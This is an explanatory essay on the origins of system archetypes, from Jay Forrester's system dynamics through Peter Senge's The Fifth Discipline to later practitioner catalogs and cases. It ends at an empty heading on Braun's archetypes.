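# The origins of the system archetypes, from Jay Forrester's system dynamics to Peter Senge's The Fifth Discipline and later catalogs

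## Forrester's system dynamics: loops, delays and the search for general models

A system archetype is a small, named pattern of feedback loops with a typical behaviour over time and a recommended remedy. Management writers use archetypes such as "shifting the burden" and "escalation" to explain why the same problems keep returning in otherwise dissimilar organizations.

Peter Senge of the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT) brought the archetypes to a wide public in *The Fifth Discipline* (1990), a book for managers. Their underlying ideas come from system dynamics, a method that the engineer Jay Forrester began developing at MIT in 1956. It uses simulations of stocks, flows, feedback loops and delays to explain how a firm, a city or an economy behaves over time. Forrester also wanted a small collection of models that would help people apply lessons from one situation to another.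 The archetypes are one way to do this, though probably not what he had in mind.

### From gun mounts to appliance factories

Forrester trained as an electrical engineer. During the Second World War he worked at MIT under Gordon Brown, a pioneer of feedback control, on servomechanisms for radar antennae and gun mounts. A gun's servomechanism measures where the gun is pointing, compares that with where it should point, and uses the difference to drive the motor. After the war he led the design of Whirlwind, an early digital computer that grew into the air defence system of North America. In 1956 he moved to MIT's new school of management, where he had a year to work out what his role should be. In his 1989 speech *The beginning of system dynamics*, he recalled that operations research, the obvious choice for an engineer, did not address the issues that separate corporate success from failure.

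Forrester learned of a problem at General Electric, whose household appliance plants in Kentucky sometimes ran three or four shifts and then, a few years later, laid off half their staff. He found the usual explanation, the business cycle, unconvincing. He asked how the company made its hiring and inventory decisions, then ruled columns in a notebook for inventories, employees and orders. He used one week's figures and the company's rules to calculate the next week's hiring, then repeated the calculation with the new figures. The results showed that employment could swing up and down even when incoming orders stayed constant.

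According to strategy+business' *The Prophet of Unintended Consequences*, the plants reminded Forrester of servo-driven guns he had seen overshoot the target, overcompensate, and miss several times on alternate sides before they settled. The distribution chain made the swings worse. In *Jay Forrester's Shock to the System*, Kleiner describes what followed a 10% rise in retail sales. Retailers ordered more to refill their shelves, waited weeks for delivery, and ordered again out of worry. Distributors and wholesalers did the same, and orders at the factory jumped by 51%. When the goods arrived, the shops had too much stock and cut their orders, and factory production fell to 3% below its starting point. Forrester suggested removing a tier of distributors, or reacting more slowly to surges in orders.

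The notebook calculation showed that the company's rules were sufficient to produce the swings, but not how much the business cycle added. Accounts differ about what happened next. *Magical systems thinking*, a Works in Progress essay otherwise sceptical of the whole approach, credits Forrester with new decision rules that damped the oscillations. Kleiner mentions only suggestions, and Forrester's own account ends with the diagnosis. Forrester said of his early consulting in general that clients usually accepted the recommendations as sound, then went back to their old practice under daily pressure. The case is fairly good evidence for the mechanism but much weaker evidence that anyone fixed the problem.

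In a 27-page memo of 1956, Forrester already proposed simulating "closed loop systems" with time delays and nonlinear relationships instead of solving equations by hand (Lane 2022, *Fons et origo*). He followed it with an article in the *Harvard Business Review* in 1958 and the book *Industrial Dynamics* in 1961. The programmer Richard Bennett, asked to code the equations for the 1958 article, wrote a compiler instead, and its successor DYNAMO became the field's standard language. In *Counterintuitive Behavior of Social Systems*, as published in *Reason*, Forrester called "industrial dynamics" a misnomer because the methods applied to complex systems of any kind, and he preferred "system dynamics".

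### Stocks, flows and loops

A stock is an accumulated quantity, such as the water in a bathtub or the goods in a warehouse. A flow is the rate at which the stock fills or drains. In *Some Basic Concepts in System Dynamics*, Forrester (2009) holds that every system consists only of these two kinds of variable. He compares them to a company's accounts, where the balance sheet lists stocks and the profit and loss statement lists flows. Stocks can also be intangible, such as a person's reputation, which good and bad actions raise or lower.

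Feedback arises when the level of a stock influences its own inflow or outflow. Someone filling a glass watches the water rise and closes the tap as it nears the top, so the water level affects the flow that raises it. This is a balancing loop, which counteracts a change and pushes the quantity toward a goal or limit. A reinforcing loop amplifies a change, whether it is an increase or a decrease. More savings earn more interest, which adds to the savings. Similarly, a bank that loses depositors may alarm those who remain and lose more of them.

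A causal loop diagram shows such structures without equations. Each arrow runs from a cause to an effect and carries a sign. A plus means that the two variables move in the same direction, other things being equal, and a minus means that they move in opposite directions. A loop is reinforcing if it has an even number of minus signs (including zero) and balancing if it has an odd number, because each minus reverses the change once and two reversals cancel out.

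The appliance plants are an example of a balancing loop. A higher inventory means a smaller shortfall against the target (minus). A larger shortfall means more hiring (plus), more hiring means more production (plus), and more production means more inventory (plus). Because the loop has one minus, a rise in inventory leads to pressure for inventory to fall. A reinforcing loop can also contain minuses, as in the case of an electronic components maker that strategy+business describes among Forrester's cases. The firm put off hiring until it had a large backlog of orders. A smaller workforce meant longer delivery times (minus), longer delivery times meant fewer orders (minus), and fewer orders made the firm still more reluctant to hire (plus). Two minuses make the loop reinforcing, and in this case it was a vicious circle in which the firm's caution about falling sales caused sales to fall.

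Diagrams often show a delayed effect with a double bar on the arrow. The Systems Thinker's *Guidelines for Drawing Causal Loop Diagrams* advises marking only delays that are significant relative to the rest of the diagram, and gives the lag between long working hours and burnout as an example.

Forrester's early work used equations and flow diagrams instead of this notation. The flow diagrams separate stocks from flows and the movement of goods from that of information; Lane traces their symbols to a 1961 memo. Causal loop diagrams entered the field in the 1970s. Simple ones appeared in *The Limits to Growth* (1972), the study of world population and industry that Donella Meadows and others wrote for the Club of Rome, and Michael Goodman's textbook *Study Notes in System Dynamics* (1974) gave one of the first formal accounts of them. Modellers first used the diagrams to explain models they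 had already built. Later, people drew them before building a model, or instead of building one, a practice other system dynamicists objected to.

### What a delay does

Most goal-seeking behaviour in system dynamics is based on one rule, which Morecroft (2025) writes in *Reflections on System Dynamics in 2025* as the desired amount minus the apparent amount, divided by the time allowed for closing the gap. The amount is "apparent" because managers act on reports, which can be late.

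A manager wants to raise a quantity from 0 to 100, and each week he adds half of the gap he perceives. If his readings are current, he adds 50 in the first week and 25 in the second, and the quantity approaches the goal without passing it. If every reading is two weeks old, he still sees 0 in the second and third weeks, so he adds 50 each time and reaches 150. In the fourth week he sees 50 and adds another 25, though the quantity is already far over the goal. In the fifth he sees 100 and does nothing. He doesn't see 150 and begin to cut until the sixth week.

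| Week | 0 | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 | 7 | 8 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Half the gap, current readings | 0 | 50 | 75 | 87.5 | 93.8 | 96.9 | 98.4 | 99.2 | 99.6 |
| Half the gap, readings two weeks old | 0 | 50 | 100 | 150 | 175 | 175 | 150 | 112.5 | 75 |
| A tenth of the gap, readings two weeks old | 0 | 10 | 20 | 30 | 39 | 47 | 54 | 60.1 | 65.4 |

The goal and the rule are the same in the first two rows, so the delay alone causes the overshoot. The quantity then falls below 44 in week 10 before rising again, and the swings slowly shrink. If the manager corrects more than about 62% of the perceived gap each week, the swings grow instead. Correcting only a tenth of the gap each week prevents the overshoot, but the quantity approaches the goal slowly. For the same reason, Forrester advised General Electric to react less sharply to a surge in orders.

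"Delay" can still be a lazy explanation for overshoot. Morecroft recalls a 1975 paper in which Nathaniel Mass and Peter Senge made this complaint and showed why a continuous system with a single stock cannot overshoot. Their example was rabbits in a closed field. As the field fills, deaths catch up with births. Once they are equal, the population stops changing. Births and deaths depend only on the population, so they stop changing too, and nothing pushes the population past the balance point. Overshoot needs a second stock. In the example above, the second stock is the information stored in the old readings, which keeps driving additions after the quantity itself has reached the goal.

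### General models

Forrester wanted such lessons to travel. Lane and Smart (1994), in *Mad, Bad and Dangerous To Know?*, trace the idea to the "general model" of *Industrial Dynamics*, which he had simplified from a real case so that it would "represent a wider class of industrial situations". That model linked customers, a producer and the producer's employment, and Forrester maintained that the simplifying had no major effect on its behaviour or on the conclusions. The class, at this stage, was a type of business situation. (His model of market growth, published in 1968, belongs to the same line.)

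In a 1963 review of the book, quoted by Lane, A. Battersby supported the approach but thought Forrester "somewhat cavalier" about estimating his parameters. Forrester held that judgement would do for a first run, and that the simulation would then show where accuracy mattered. Battersby called that a dangerous doctrine, a warning that is relevant to any such model.

Forrester (1968) changed what he meant by a "class" of systems. Replying in the journal *Management Science* to two critics, Ansoff and Slevin, he put systems in the same class if the same structure could represent them, whatever they were made of. His example was a swinging pendulum and a simplified system of employment and inventory, which match exactly. A pendulum's position changes at a rate given by its velocity, and its velocity changes in the direction of the resting point, in proportion to the pendulum's distance from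 it. In the employment and inventory system, inventory takes the place of position and employment takes the place of velocity.

Let x be the inventory above its target and w the number of workers above what steady sales require. If each worker makes p units a month, and the firm hires h workers a month for every unit of shortfall, then:

dx/dt = pw and dw/dt = −hx, so d²x/dt² = −phx

This is the equation of a pendulum making small swings, and its period is 2π/√(ph). If each worker makes ten units a month and the company hires three workers a month for every thousand units short, the cycle takes about 36 months, even though sales are constant. When inventory climbs back to its target, the workforce is at its largest, so production pushes inventory past the target. Forrester acknowledged in 2009 that this bare loop oscillates forever, and that modeling friction in a clock, or whatever changes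 the size of business cycles, requires more structure.

Two systems that obey the same equation will behave alike, but only studying a particular factory can show whether it hires according to that equation. Forrester nevertheless claimed that a structure understood in one setting is "understood in all settings", and supported the claim with an anecdote. Doctors in Palo Alto once described an experimental treatment to him, and he correctly guessed from his model of cities that it would cause atrophy of the pancreas. This is weak evidence, because it is a single guess and there is no record of how often such guesses were wrong.

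That model of cities came from *Urban Dynamics* (1969), which Forrester wrote after months of discussions with John Collins, a former mayor of Boston, and people Collins brought in from politics and business. In one run he added an ideal job-training programme that turned unskilled workers into skilled ones for free. Unemployment rose, and it took him a day to find out why. Businesses stopped doing training they would otherwise have done, which cancelled about half of the effect. The surplus of skilled workers pushed others back into the unskilled pool, which cancelled nearly all the rest. The programme's publicity also drew unemployed people from other cities.

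System dynamicists call this compensating feedback, meaning a balancing loop that cancels the effect of an intervention. Forrester made it one of several principles of complex systems. He argued that such systems are insensitive to most policy changes, and that the cause of a problem often lies far from its symptoms in time and place. He also held that short-run and long-run effects tend to be opposite, and that complex social systems "tend toward a condition of poor performance". Lane and Smart find the roots of the later archetypes in these principles. They also note that Forrester offered the principles as empirical observations, though what he observed was mostly models. His earlier general models had started from company cases, whereas the urban model was a carefully argued hypothesis. When he showed the training result to his Boston advisers, one of them remarked that Detroit had the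 country's best job-training programme and its fastest-rising unemployment, which is suggestive but hardly a test. Works in Progress puts the upper limit of such analysis at about a supply chain under the tight control of management, well short of a city.

Forrester made his boldest statement in 1980, when he called for a library of the fundamental structures that generate managers' difficulties and asserted that "probably twenty basic structures" would span 90% of the policy issues most managers meet. He offered the production-distribution model of 1961 as an example but did not list the twenty structures to support the figure. The nearest thing Lane and Smart report is a catalogue of seventeen generic models that Alan Graham compiled at MIT in 1988 for teaching, but it does not show what share of managers' problems the models cover.

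Forrester repeated the claim in 1991, this time referring to "general, transferable, computerized cases". Rockart (2004), in *Might Twenty Models Cover Ninety Percent of All Situations Managers Encounter?*, takes that wording seriously. Such a case is a complete mathematical model of a particular kind of situation, such as the spread of a new product among buyers, so it contains much more than a diagram of a few loops. Two models may have all the same loops and still be worth treating as separate cases, because a manager needs to know what the stocks and flows represent.

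Lane and Smart think that the assertion "can never be proven", because a model's standing comes from acceptance by the people who use it, not from any formal procedure. Rockart disagrees, and he seems to be right about coverage, since one can define a population of firms, sample it, and count how many a given model fits with little or no change. He had begun to try this with two simplified models, one of the collapse of the *Saturday Evening Post* and one of the airline People Express. He planned to test the first on other magazines and the second on other point-to-point airlines, then to widen each population until the model stopped being a useful guide.

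## Simulation and observation behind the archetypes of The Fifth Discipline

Senge's archetypes have two main sources. One is simulation, above all Forrester's 1968 model of market growth. The other is a 1982 magazine article in which Donella Meadows, who co-wrote *The Limits to Growth*, drew simple loop diagrams of recurring social problems.

### A firm that limits its own growth

Forrester presented the market growth model much more simply than the models in *Industrial Dynamics*, emphasizing the feedback loops and giving less detail about quantities. Senge worked through a version of it for managers in *Systems Principles for Leadership* (1985). He did not cite Forrester's article there, but he used the same example in another paper that year, and Lane and Smart trace that use to Forrester's 1968 model.

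The model starts with a reinforcing loop. As long as the firm can meet demand, more demand brings in more revenue. The firm spends some of the revenue on salespeople, advertising and new products, which raise demand again. On its own, this loop would produce endless growth.

A balancing loop runs through the firm's capacity, which Senge at first holds fixed. When demand outgrows capacity, deliveries take longer or quality falls. Customers notice only after a delay, and then each salesperson sells less. Demand therefore keeps rising for a while after it exceeds capacity. In the simulation, it starts falling around month 40, while the firm is still adding salespeople.

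At that point a sales manager sees lower sales per head, shrinking commissions and poor morale. Senge simulated one obvious response, a sales promotion at month 46. Demand rose 15% in three months, but nine months after the promotion began it had fallen back to its earlier depressed level. The extra orders had strained capacity further, and customers reacted to the worse service. This is compensating feedback, as in the job-training run of Forrester's model of cities. Senge expected the same result from sales training, bigger incentives or firing the weakest salespeople, because none of these changes capacity.

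He then added a second balancing loop, in which management compares the delivery time with a goal and orders more capacity when deliveries are too slow. The gap between the two can now close either because the firm raises capacity to meet demand or because customers leave until demand matches capacity. If the firm is slow to expand, the loss of customers closes the gap first. In the simulation, delivery times fall back to the goal within about a year of the crisis, which removes the evidence that the firm needed more capacity.

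The goal can also move. Senge's example is a firm that aims to deliver in two months, never manages it in less than two and a half, and gradually adjusts its goal. In the simulation, the goal slips from 2 months to 2.6 by month 40. The firm invests according to the gap it perceives between its delivery time and its goal, so the slip reduces the pressure to expand. If deliveries took four months, for example, the gap would shrink from 2 months to 1.4, and the pressure would fall by 30%.

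Over 15 simulated years, the firm grew and then stagnated. Senge and his colleagues had used the model in training courses for thousands of managers, most of whom expected growth with occasional setbacks. An advertising campaign or a larger marketing budget at month 46 made no lasting difference. Senge then held the delivery goal fixed and changed nothing else. After 10 years, demand was 8 times higher than in the run where the goal eroded, and after 15 years it was 23 times higher.

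These figures are model results, not data from firms, and they assume an unlimited market and unlimited finance for expansion. Both multiples look impressive because the fixed-goal firm pulls ahead by about 23% a year, which compounds for as long as the market has room. A real firm that already held a third of a fixed-size market could at most triple its sales, however fast it delivered.

The stagnation result seems more robust than the multiples. Senge reports that he could vary the numerical assumptions substantially and still get growth followed by a plateau or decline. Very carefully chosen values gave modest continued growth, but no plausible set let the firm reach its potential without a change in structure. He doesn't list the values he tried. He also concedes that managers can hardly tell from the available statistics whether a shortfall in demand began inside or outside the firm.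 A test would therefore need records of delivery times, goals and capacity orders, as well as sales.

Senge did draw on some experience with firms, including a large capital goods manufacturer. A modelling study there lasting more than a year led senior managers to conclude that their own production and inventory policies were losing them market share. In the next downturn the company kept production steady while competitors cut back, and it gained market share and profit. When another downturn came four years later, it returned to sharp cuts because production managers still feared being blamed for excess stock. The case is encouraging, but it concerns inventory rather than expansion, and Senge doesn't name the company or compare it with similar firms.

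### Meadows' diagrams of persistent problems

Meadows' article "Whole Earth Models and Systems" appeared in the summer 1982 issue of *CoEvolution Quarterly*. She began by observing that nobody wants hunger, poverty or arms races, yet societies keep producing them despite much effort to stop. She attributed these problems to how the parts of a system are related, and concluded that looking for a culprit is mostly a waste of time.

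*All quotes from Donella Meadows* reproduces passages in which several of the later archetypes are recognisable. Meadows wrote that a system that takes its goals from its own performance is "very likely to drift ...", which describes the eroding goals archetype. She also argued that growth depends at any moment on the scarcest input. Bread without yeast will not rise however much flour the baker adds, so controlling growth means looking for the next limit. She recommended finding a shared goal where several actors pull a system in different directions and cancel one another's efforts.

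According to Lane and Smart, Meadows turned the principles in *Urban Dynamics* into causal loop diagrams and added her own insights. They say that half of the archetypes in Senge's book take their form from her article, and that all of them take their style from it. They do not specify which half, but they attribute "shifting the burden to the intervenor" to her, and eroding goals is very probably another.

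Meadows's diagrams drew partly on simulation. Some of the principles came from Forrester's models, and she presented the systems view as something demonstrated through global models. She added a range of familiar problems that seemed to behave in the same way. These examples help suggest a mechanism, but she named the problems without measuring them.

Meadows also chose these problems because they persist. "Many social policies work", she wrote, and she reserved the new way of looking at problems for those that resist solution. Senge quoted this passage in 1985 but stopped just before the sentence about policies that work. He went on to say that attempts to manipulate symptoms in a complex system are "rarely successful", but a collection of failures can't support a claim about how often such attempts succeed.

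Later events counted against one of his own examples. He thought it very likely that higher taxes would fail to reduce the American budget deficit, because slower growth would shrink the tax base. Congress raised taxes in 1990 and 1993, and the budget was in surplus by 1998. An economic boom helped, so this doesn't show that the tax increases closed the deficit alone, but the compensating loop was evidently too weak to cancel their effect.

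### Who identified the archetypes

Senge and his co-authors give a different account in *The Fifth Discipline Fieldbook* (1994), a practical companion to the book. They trace the archetypes to Innovation Associates, a consulting firm, in the mid-1980s. Its president, Charles Kiefer, wanted a simpler way to convey system dynamics than computer models and large causal maps. Jennifer Kemeny then developed eight diagrams with Michael Goodman and Senge, partly from notes by John Sterman, a system dynamicist at MIT. Shorter accounts credit Senge, Goodman, Kemeny and Kiefer with identifying the archetypes.

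The two stories are mostly compatible. The *Fieldbook* describes "limits to growth" and "shifting the burden" as translations of structures that Forrester and other pioneers described in the 1960s and 1970s. The dates also fit. In his May 1985 paper, Senge quotes Meadows' article, discusses shifting the burden to the intervenor, and cites a chapter he had written with Kiefer the year before. Lane and Smart report that in his other 1985 paper he introduced "archetypal structures" by analogy with archetypal personalities such as the eccentric inventor. They discussed generic structures with Goodman before they published, so they had heard from at least one member of the group.

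The disagreement is over the word "identified". If Lane and Smart are right about Meadows' article, the group at Innovation Associates selected and redrew half of the patterns rather than discovering them, and assembled a set that managers could use. That is still a real contribution. Kemeny probably deserves more credit for it than she usually gets, since the *Fieldbook* puts her first among those who developed the diagrams.

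Meadows also reused the material in her posthumous book *Thinking in Systems* (2008), which includes a part adapted from the 1982 article. Because her list of patterns and Senge's share a source, agreement between them is weak evidence that the patterns are real.

Some of the mechanisms are much older than either list and come from outside system dynamics. In lectures published in 1833, the economist William Forster Lloyd described how herders overgraze a common pasture, an example that Garrett Hardin took up in "The Tragedy of the Commons" (1968). In 1838, Pierre-François Verhulst published an equation for population growth that levels off at a limit. Lewis Fry Richardson modelled arms races in the 1930s, treating each country as arming in response to the other. In 1968, the sociologist Robert Merton described how famous scientists get more credit than lesser-known ones for similar work,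 which he called the Matthew effect.

### Shifting the burden

*The Fifth Discipline* explains two archetypes, limits to growth and shifting the burden, at length before the rest. Shifting the burden begins with a problem that has a quick remedy for its symptoms and a slower remedy for its cause. One of Senge's examples is a manager who calls in human resources specialists to deal with a difficult employee instead of learning to handle such problems himself.

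There are two balancing loops. In the first, more unsolved problems lead to more calls to specialists (plus), and more calls leave fewer problems unsolved (minus). In the second, more unsolved problems can lead managers to work on their own skills (plus), which also leaves fewer problems unsolved (minus), but only after a delay. Because both loops reduce the problem, using the faster one seems harmless.

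The harm comes from a third loop. When managers call specialists more often, they get less practice and so have less skill (minus). Less skill means more problems that they cannot solve (minus), which leads to more calls (plus). Because the loop has two minuses, it is reinforcing, and the firm comes to depend on the specialists.

A small calculation shows why nobody may notice. Suppose managers meet ten such problems a month and can at first settle eight without help, but each month they settle two fewer than they can because calling a specialist is quicker. Suppose also that their ability depends on practice, so the number they can settle falls each month halfway toward the number they did settle.

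| Month | 0 | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Problems managers could settle | 8 | 7 | 6 | 5 | 4 | 3 | 2 |
| Problems they do settle | 6 | 5 | 4 | 3 | 2 | 1 | 0 |
| Problems specialists settle | 4 | 5 | 6 | 7 | 8 | 9 | 10 |

Between them, the managers and specialists solve all ten problems every month, so the record looks perfect. If the specialists left at the start, two problems a month would go unsolved, compared with eight if they left in month 6. This result depends on the assumption that skill fades without practice. If managers learned by watching the specialists, the third loop could run the other way, and the quick remedy would be a good one.

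Senge advises strengthening the slow remedy and using the quick one only to gain time. When the quick remedy is an outside helper, he treats the pattern as a special case, shifting the burden to the intervenor. The special case may well have appeared in print under that name before the general one, since Meadows wrote about it in 1982. In 1985 Senge applied it to food aid, which he said reduces deaths at first but increases starvation 10 to 20 years later. He gave no figures for this claim, which is much larger than the one about specialists.

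### The ten entries in the book

The appendix of *The Fifth Discipline* has ten entries. Senge counted nine archetypes, out of about a dozen that he said researchers had found, because he treated the intervenor pattern as a special case. Leaving out the balancing process with delay as well, which is more of a building block than a story, gives the eight that later writers often say the book contains.

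The last column of the table gives the earliest source known for each mechanism, which is often older than the name or the diagram.

| Archetype | Loops | Typical behaviour | Remedy | Earliest known source |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Balancing process with delay | One balancing loop with a delay | Overshoot and swings, or giving up too soon | Be patient, or shorten the delay | Control engineering; Forrester (1958) for firms |
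| Limits to growth | A reinforcing loop and a balancing loop | Growth slows, stops or reverses | Ease the limit instead of pushing growth | Verhulst (1838) |
| Shifting the burden | Two balancing loops and a reinforcing side effect | The quick remedy is used more and more while the ability to fix the cause declines | Strengthen the slow remedy | Forrester and others (1960s–70s), according to the *Fieldbook* |
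| Shifting the burden to the intervenor | The same, with an outside helper as the quick remedy | Growing dependence on the helper | Build the system's own abilities | Meadows (1982), according to Lane and Smart |
| Eroding goals | Two balancing loops, one acting on performance and one on the goal | Goal and performance decline together | Hold the goal | Forrester (1968) |
| Escalation | Two balancing loops that together form a reinforcing one | Each side's efforts provoke greater efforts from the other | Seek an outcome that suits both, or de-escalate first | Richardson (1930s) |
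| Success to the successful | Two reinforcing loops that compete for one resource | One side thrives and the other dwindles | Set a goal that covers both, or separate their resources | Merton (1968) |
| Tragedy of the commons | A reinforcing loop for each user and balancing loops through the shared resource | Use rises, then everyone's gains fall | Regulate use, preferably by rules the users help to design | Lloyd (1833) |
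| Fixes that fail | A balancing loop and a delayed reinforcing one | The symptom improves, then returns or gets worse | Keep to the long-term solution | Forrester (1969) |
| Growth and underinvestment | A reinforcing loop and two balancing ones, often with a sliding goal | Growth stalls and investment seems unnecessary | Build capacity ahead of demand and hold standards | Forrester (1968) |

"Fixes that fail" and "shifting the burden" are easy to confuse. In "fixes that fail," the fix brings the symptom back, as when the sales promotion overloaded the firm. In "shifting the burden," the fix may keep working well, but those who use it become less able to do without it.

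The entries also differ in size. Growth and underinvestment contains limits to growth, and usually eroding goals as well, so the ten are not separate findings. Senge did not count how many management problems they cover. In 1985 he believed "well less than 50" generic structures would capture a significant portion of the dynamics of organisations, a looser version of Forrester's claim about twenty structures.

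### How the archetypes reached managers

Most of the mechanisms were in print before 1990, so The Fifth Discipline mainly added a format and a setting. Each entry in its appendix has a diagram, a short description, a warning sign, a management principle and a business example. A reader can therefore go from a complaint heard at work to a possible cause without writing an equation. Meadows, quoted by Lane and Smart, had already described such patterns as "computer-free systems insights that any adult can carry in his or her head". Senge offered her patterns and others to people who ran companies.

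Years before *The Fifth Discipline*, Senge (1985), in *The New Management*, described an MIT programme in which participants, mostly chief executives, worked with senior members of Forrester's group. The executives wanted companies with fewer layers of management, in which local people made local decisions. William O'Brien, president of the Hanover insurance companies, for example, wanted as few levels of management as possible. Senge argued that spreading decisions does little good if the people making them cannot see how marketing, production and finance affect one another. A set of simple patterns was an easy way to teach these connections.

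The programme also supplied much of the book's setting. In March 1985 Senge compared the new kind of company to the DC-3, the first commercially successful airliner, which combined five technologies that no earlier aircraft had. At the time he had three ingredients for his company: experiments with less authoritarian management, research on creativity, and the study of complex systems. By 1990 he had five "disciplines" to match the aircraft's five technologies. The fifth, systems thinking, joined the other four (personal mastery, mental models, shared vision and team learning). Managers who would not have read a book on simulation bought one about learning and leadership, and it sold more than a million copies.

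Because The Fifth Discipline leaves out the simulations, its readers have to take the behaviour of its models on trust. The book retells the market growth model as the story of WonderTech, an electronics company that lets its delivery times slip, and readers can follow every loop. But most of the managers in Senge's training courses had considered the same structure and predicted the wrong behaviour, and they discovered their mistake only when they used a simulation. Readers who draw a diagram of their own company have no such way to check their predictions.

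## Practitioners' cases and the later catalogs

After 1990, consultants and researchers close to Senge tried to give managers more help using the archetypes. They turned the archetypes into procedures, added new archetypes, and collected cases from companies. Much of their work appeared in The Systems Thinker, a newsletter founded by Daniel Kim, who wrote his doctoral dissertation at MIT with Senge on the committee.

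### Theories with instructions

In *Systems Archetypes II*, Kim (1994) called the archetypes a "paint-by-numbers" set, into which users fit examples from their own work. In *Systems Archetypes as Dynamic Theories*, Kim (1995) went further and restated each archetype as a small theory with a structure, a predicted behaviour and three prescribed actions. For limits to growth, which he called "limits to success", he predicted that further effort would bring diminishing returns, and he prescribed, among other actions, looking for limits before they begin to affect growth.

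This improves on Senge's format, because a stated prediction can turn out to be wrong. But Kim's predictions are vague. In fixes that fail, the symptom eases "for a short while" and then returns or gets worse. This prediction has no time limit, so a fix that still works after five years doesn't disprove it, because the fix may fail later.

Kim's example is a company whose employees would not switch to a better email system. The information systems group saw this as success to the successful, because the more people used the old system, the more useful and comfortable it became. The group therefore looked for ways to make the old system's success help the new one, instead of pointing out the old one's faults. Kim writes that the group's experience corroborated the loops, but the same experience had suggested the archetype, and he doesn't report whether anyone switched.

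Kim and Lannon's *A Pocket Guide to Using the Archetypes*, first printed in 1994, breaks the use of each archetype into seven steps. In the steps for limits to success, managers compare how quickly the business doubles with how long it takes to raise the limit. Suppose a company's customers double every year, and it needs 18 months to hire and train technical support staff. When the new staff are ready, the company will have about 2.8 times as many customers (2 to the power 1.5), so a manager who hires only enough staff to cover today's shortage will then face a larger one.

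### Field evidence from a car maker

The most detailed case is in Kim's dissertation, *A Framework and Methodology for Linking Individual and Organizational Learning* (1993). A product development team at a large manufacturer, which he calls "Cars, Inc.", volunteered for an MIT pilot project. From January 1992 its managers met the researchers every four to six weeks. They interviewed colleagues, drew causal loop diagrams of what they heard, and looked for archetypes in the diagrams. About 50 people also attended two-day workshops. Kim worked as a member of the team rather than as an outside observer.

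One of the problems was a shortage of electrical power. Each component team wanted more power to improve its component, and engineers' home departments judged them by their own components. Total demand exceeded supply. A group set up to solve the problem met for six to eight weeks and closed only about 5% of the gap. Its members were reluctant to ask for a decision from above because that would look like failure. When one of them did ask his manager for help, the manager asked if he was saying his team had failed.

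Some members of the group then attended a workshop and recognised their problem as a tragedy of the commons. They told the others that the component teams could not solve it among themselves, and the group took a list of options to the head of the car programme, who also knew the archetype. He decided who would give up power, and the engineers accepted his decision. He believed they would otherwise have lost another couple of months and the prototypes would not have run.

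The interviews are fairly good evidence that the archetype let the engineers ask for a decision without admitting failure, since both sides describe it that way. They are weaker evidence that the engineers needed a diagram to do so, because the project was also encouraging managers to welcome bad news, and that might have been enough. Kim concedes that many of his recommendations look like basic resource allocation.

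His remedy may also be too narrow. He thought users of a commons would rarely find a solution themselves and should usually hand the decision to a higher authority. Elinor Ostrom's *Governing the Commons* (1990) describes pastures, forests and irrigation systems that their users had managed for generations. The engineers at Cars, Inc. were in a worse position to bargain than those users, because their departments would have blamed them for any concession.

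The project's most impressive number comes from its work on another problem, late parts. Engineers hid delays, hoping another team would report one first. One part went from one week late to six and a half weeks late between two weekly reports. In a mapping session in August 1992, the managers started with the "fixes that fail" archetype and added loops until they saw the reporting delay as a leverage point. The programme's leaders then tried to respond well to bad news. When the team built its prototypes, 87% of the parts were available, compared with about 50% in most programmes and never more than 60%.

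That gap seems too large to be ordinary variation. But Kim says he cannot attribute it directly to the mapping, and the team had volunteered and changed several things at once. The archetype was only a starting point, since the managers identified the crucial delay from their own knowledge of how engineers reported problems. One manager said the team rarely drew archetypes and mostly used them to talk problems through, so a shared vocabulary may have mattered more to this team than the loops.

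### From a complaint to an archetype

Beginners find it hard to choose an archetype. Michael Goodman and Art Kleiner offered a chart to help in *Using the Archetype Family Tree as a Diagnostic Tool*, a *Systems Thinker* article first published in the winter of 1993–94. The user first decides whether the concern is growth or a problem that will not go away, then follows a branch of short statements until one sounds familiar.

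Their example is a small lawn care company that regularly ran short of cash because its business was seasonal. Because the problem was persistent, the owners took the problem-fixing branch, which starts with a balancing loop. Here, a cash shortage led to borrowing, which relieved the shortage. The next statement on the branch, that the fix "comes back to haunt me", was true because debt payments caused new shortages, so the owners had reached fixes that fail. The statement after that, that the user is not dealing with the underlying cause, leads to shifting the burden. The owners concluded that easy borrowing had encouraged loose spending and distracted them from weak financial controls. The recommended remedy was a tighter budget and better financial tools.

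This is sensible advice, but the tree cannot show that the diagnosis is right. A seasonal company that earns as much as it spends over the year can borrow every winter and repay the loan with interest every summer. If it spends 5% more than it earns, its debt will grow however carefully it borrows. A user would need the company's accounts to tell these cases apart, because recognizing a familiar pattern is not enough. The tree also has no branch for problems that fit none of the archetypes. Goodman and Kleiner encourage users to try several archetypes and add loops freely, which makes the method flexible but also makes it hard to show that a diagnosis is wrong.

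### Partners who become adversaries

Kemeny's *Accidental Adversaries* (1994) added a four-loop archetype to explain why alliances turn hostile. In the outer loop, partner A helps B succeed, B's success leads B to help A, and A's success allows it to help B more. Every link in this loop is positive, so the loop is reinforcing, and it is the reason for the partnership.

Each partner also has its own balancing loop. When A's results disappoint, A looks for a fix (minus), which improves A's results (plus). B's loop works the same way.

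The fourth loop arises because the fixes have side effects. Worse results for A lead to more fixes by A (minus), which obstruct B (plus). The obstruction hurts B's results (minus), so B makes fixes of its own (minus). B's fixes obstruct A (plus), which worsens A's results further (minus). The four minuses make this loop reinforcing, and it can overwhelm the cooperation the partners began with.

Kemeny's case is about Procter & Gamble and Walmart. In the 1970s and 1980s, Procter & Gamble used price promotions to increase its profits, which raised Walmart's costs. Walmart responded by stocking up at the discount and selling the goods at the normal price after the promotion ended. Procter & Gamble then sold more at a discount than it had planned and received no orders for months, so it promoted even harder. When people from both companies met to map the problem, they found that each company's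 behaviour made sense from its own position. Procter & Gamble offered Walmart a steady low price instead of promotions, and within a few years announced that it would give up promotions altogether.

Escalation looks similar, but there each side measures its success against the other's, so one side's gain is the other's loss. Accidental adversaries have separate measures of success and can gain or lose together. They may only need to learn what their fixes do to each other, whereas rivals in an arms race may understand each other perfectly and still need a treaty. The difference also depends on intent, which a loop diagram cannot show, and a partner that profits from obstruction has an incentive to call it an accident.

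The case shows that the remedy is feasible, though Kemeny gives no profit figures from before and after the change. People first recognised the structure in this case, so it cannot serve as an independent test.

### Braun's ten archetypes

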